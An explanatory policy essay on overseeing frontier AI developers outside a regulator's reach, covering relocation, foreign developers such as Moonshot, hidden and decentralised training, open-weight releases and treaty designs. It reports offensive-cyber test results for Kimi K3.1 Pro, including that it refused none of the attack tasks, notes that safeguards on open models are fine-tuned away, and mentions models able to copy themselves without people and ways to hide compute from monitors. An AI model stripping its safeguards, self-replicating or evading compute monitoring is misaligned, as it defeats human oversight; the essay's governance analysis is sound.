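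The definition of total compute could favour some companies even more. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly four million H100-equivalents, and Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them. If chips used to select advertisements counted in the total, DeepMind could devote all its compute to research and still use only about 40% of Google's total. Mowshowitz reports that one OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, has mixed feelings about the bill because of its fractional caps. The state could reduce the unfairness by exempting a fixed amount of research compute for every developer and counting only compute that runs frontier models. It could also watch for developers that give away computing time just to earn a larger research allowance.

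Slower development delays benefits as well as dangers. Amodei, who began as a biologist, entered AI because he believed it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research, and he still expects great gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction. Blocking a release keeps a finished model from people who could use it now. A research cap lets them keep using existing models, possibly at lower prices, but delays later ones. SB 27 would let a developer use a new model for safety work from the first day. But a better method for finding a model's flaws may also improve the training of the next one, and the state would have to decide whether the cap applies to it.

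## What can be done about developers outside a regulator's reach?

Evaluators, licences and stop orders all depend on a government being able to find and punish the developer. A government has less power over a company that has moved abroad, a foreign company that only sells into its market, a secret project, or a network of volunteers with no company behind it.

### A company that moves or trains abroad

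If an American company trains a model in Malaysia, the US government can still fine it, demand its records and forbid its staff to use the model. But American inspectors have no right to enter a Malaysian data centre, and the compute provider there does not have to answer their questions. US law could partly make up for this by requiring companies to keep full training logs in the United States, or by forbidding them to train in countries that refuse inspectors.

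If a developer moves its headquarters, researchers and servers abroad, its former home government has no offices to inspect and few assets to seize, but it can still close its market. A developer that has left Europe might earn $20 billion a year, including $6 billion from European customers. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, while exclusion from the market would cost the developer $6 billion every year. Exclusion would also hurt those customers, so the threat is less believable if hospitals and banks depend on the model.

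Closing the market to a developer also affects only what it sells there. A relocated company could keep its best model to itself and sell the drugs or software that the model helps to design.

The alternative is to put pressure on the host country. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls a country that attracts developers with lax rules a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Governments that regulate AI would have little reason to send it advanced chips. Since each generation of chips is soon out of date, the haven would have to keep buying new ones. The argument holds while a few allied countries make the best chips, but it fails if the haven can buy comparable ones elsewhere.

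### A foreign developer that sells into the market

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was never under American or British supervision. Both governments can test what it sells, but they cannot put evaluators in its offices, protect its whistleblowers or find out which models it uses internally. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights (the trained parameters) by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the two governments' testing bodies, report their joint evaluation of the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

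Under the EU AI Act, most developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering a general-purpose model in the EU. This gives the authorities someone to question, though the representative knows only what the developer passes on.

Cloud companies, app stores and download sites are often within a regulator's reach when the developer isn't. A law could forbid them to offer a frontier model unless its developer had filed a risk report and allowed tests. A bank, for example, would then struggle to find a lawful supplier of an unreported model. A criminal could still download it from a foreign site, so duties on distributors do more to protect ordinary customers than to stop attackers.

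Sanctions can cut a developer off from banks, partners and chips. The November remote-access rule already limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Such measures may slow a developer, but they don't encourage it to be open about safety unless the government says what the developer must change for them to be lifted.

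### Secret projects

Tools that rely on developers to declare their projects don't work on secret ones. Overseers then have to rely on intelligence, which is more likely to find large projects than small ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100.

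At half their peak speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would take about 230 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, and six years to match the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. A project small enough to hide is therefore well behind today's leaders if it trains from scratch, but it could instead steal a model or start from an open-weight one.

Frontier AI researchers are harder to hide than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier work. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same city, rival governments might notice. Watching for such moves will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

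A private project hidden inside a country is still subject to that country's police, and its employees can report it to the authorities. In a state project, the authorities themselves are keeping the secret, so an employee may need to flee the country before speaking up. Foreign governments would have to rely on satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and defectors to detect it.

Even a country with nothing to hide can't easily prove that its military data centres contain no AI project. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Scher and colleagues propose adding "challenge inspections", in which inspectors visit a site because another country suspects it. The START precedent is encouraging, but inspectors can count missiles by sight, whereas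 a room of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing.

### Projects with no responsible company

Every decentralised run so far has had organisers whom a regulator could approach. If a future run had no organisers, the authorities could fine individual contributors, but each fine would remove only one machine. If the project paid its contributors, the authorities could also act against the exchanges that convert the rewards into ordinary money.

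Hardware rules might reach some of these projects. Scher and colleagues would require any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility, including chips in separate machines "networked to perform workloads together". Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have eight B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, which would exceed the limit on its own. Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer graphics cards, each far below the limit. Its network might still count as one cluster, but enforcing the rule would mean finding hundreds of separate computers.

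Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic of a training run. A provider could look for the regular bursts of traffic that occur when machines like those used to train Covenant-72B exchange results. But a careful operator could disguise the bursts, and the search would involve watching everybody else's traffic too.

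Another option is to restrict research on decentralised training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names this as work that an international agreement might prohibit, because it could make the agreement impossible to verify. Such a ban would be hard to justify at present, because Google develops similar methods for its own data centres and decentralised runs are still far from the frontier.

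### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, even if it obeys every order from a regulator. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a company can patch or withdraw a closed model, but OpenAI could not reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Users can switch off any filter that comes with such a model, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open models to disable their safeguards.

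A developer can instead try not to teach the model a dangerous skill. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown as Moonshot scaled up its later training. The company traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

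Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
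| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. A model very good at reading and writing code apparently needs little special instruction to attack it. Someone with the model's weights could also train it on the removed material.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in simulated company networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on these tests. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on one small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, too few attempts to rank them. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack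 cost about $42. The networks had no active defenders, and neither model broke into the hardest one.

According to Martin, the American government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. About five months later, anyone could download a model that did as well on these tests, so controlling the American developer had gained only a little time.

Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that defenders can use it too. This argument concerns what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. But the developer of a closed model can watch for attacks and cut off the attacker, so other open models are a fairer comparison. In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's model did slightly better than K3.1 Pro, which suggests the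 release adds little risk, while AISI's results suggest it adds more. The safety report also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up.

Regulators could attach conditions to each stage of a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying release to concrete safety tests and withholding the weights of any model that fails them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes releasing a model gradually, for example through the developer's own service and then to selected researchers. It also describes watermarks in the weights that help to identify modified copies. A watermark may show where a copy came from, but it can't stop anyone from running the copy.

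Time for testing may matter more. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launching the model, but AISI published its test results 46 days after the launch. A mandatory 60-day wait would have let the results influence the decision to publish the weights, but only China could easily impose one on Moonshot. Open models trail closed ones by months, and other countries can use that time to repair vulnerable software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's most advanced closed models in 2027.

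### What would close the window

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks which changes would leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they later decided to. *The Closing Window* lists 15 and judges how hard each would be to undo:

| Reversal | Changes |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need much less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without people |
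| Difficult | Existing chips too scattered to track; new chip production too scattered to track; better distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power between countries |
| Possible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Several of these problems make others worse. As algorithms improve, for example, smaller clusters can train dangerous models, so a given number of untracked chips poses a greater risk. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ after about four years at the slow rate, or a little over one year at the fast rate.

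Barnett argues that governments should prevent the training of a dangerous model because controlling its use afterwards is much harder. A model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, and no known method can prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. If the model can do AI research, even a small cluster running it could help produce more dangerous successors.

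The largest open models are less portable than this suggests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so the model would not quite fit. But smaller models keep improving, and anyone can currently rent a bigger cluster.

Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" very broadly, to include models that could substantially help to develop a harmful model, or that someone could modify to do so. Barnett assumes that existing models fall outside this definition and that people could keep using them. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which makes that assumption doubtful. If some current models already meet the definition, part of the window has closed.

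Nobody knows how far chips can spread before restraint becomes impossible, so Barnett recommends acting early. Most of the proposed steps are modest, such as tracking chips, reporting capabilities and talking to China. One would directly prevent the spread of chip ownership by having governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent instead. Renting would keep compute widely available and easy to monitor. But it would also give more power to a few cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves, and Barnett counts AI companies' influence among the threats to restraint.

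### The dangers of restraint itself

Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. They would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times that limit, and the main training phase of DeepSeek's V4-Pro alone used nearly ten times the limit. Companies could still run old models, but they would lose much of the money they have committed to hardware for new ones, and medicine and science would lose any advances the new models might have brought.

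The political dangers are harder to limit. Governments would monitor computing, question researchers about their work and forbid some lines of study. Officials could use the same powers to harass critics or protect a favoured company. The United States and China would each have a veto over the agreement's decisions, while countries that did not join would be denied AI chips.

Enforcement could also cause the conflict that the agreement is meant to prevent. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, and members may go beyond sanctions to disrupt such work. If an intelligence agency mistook a large weather simulation for a forbidden run, one nuclear power could sabotage another's data centre. Barnett warns that even the prospect of a ban may lead states to stockpile chips beforehand.

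Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of these drawbacks. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more than inspections do. They also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The drawbacks look small if superintelligence is near and its developers can't control it, but if it is distant, the world would accept surveillance now to avoid a danger that might never arrive. A government weighing the 10% chance of extinction should also consider how likely the agreement is to fail or start a war.

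### Two international designs

Belfield's plan would let frontier development continue. It has four parts: national rules for large training runs, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement that denies advanced chips to countries without adequate rules, and a joint frontier project led by the United States and its allies.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
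|---|---|---|
| Members | As many countries as possible, led by the United States and China | The United States and its allies, probably without China |
| Training rules | Approval from 10²² FLOP, prohibition above 10²⁴ | Risk assessment, and perhaps later approval, above about 10²⁶ |
| Chips to verify | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, its use, and new production | Sales of advanced chips and use of the largest data centres |
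| Other checks | Code, training data and researchers' work | Safety tests and security at 5 to 10 large companies |

The lower limit makes Scher and colleagues' agreement much more sensitive to missing chips. Running at half their peak speed, 5,000 untracked H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days but would need about 15 months to pass 10²⁶. If hundreds of firms owned large clusters, the agreement could work only by reversing much of that spread, with inspectors in every facility and smaller clusters moved into monitored buildings. The draft gives countries 120 days to do this, which is ambitious even now and would get harder with every additional owner. Scher and colleagues treat the spread of hardware as a reason not to wait.

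Belfield's plan would work badly if there were many chip manufacturers, because access to new chips is the main reward for joining. Having many chip owners would be less of a problem, since random audits may be enough when only very large training runs matter. Belfield also says the case for all four institutions would be much weaker if distributed training or algorithms improved greatly. The national rules could survive because they apply to companies, and so could cooperation between government testing bodies. The joint project would have more rivals, since it depends on frontier training being too expensive for almost everyone else.

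Belfield discusses an earlier proposal for an International AI Organisation, which would certify countries' regulations instead of inspecting individual projects, much as international bodies do for aviation and shipping. Members could refuse to buy AI services from uncertified countries. That pressure would not depend on who makes or owns the chips, so it suits a world of widespread compute better. But it would influence only countries whose developers want foreign customers, and it would not reveal secret projects.
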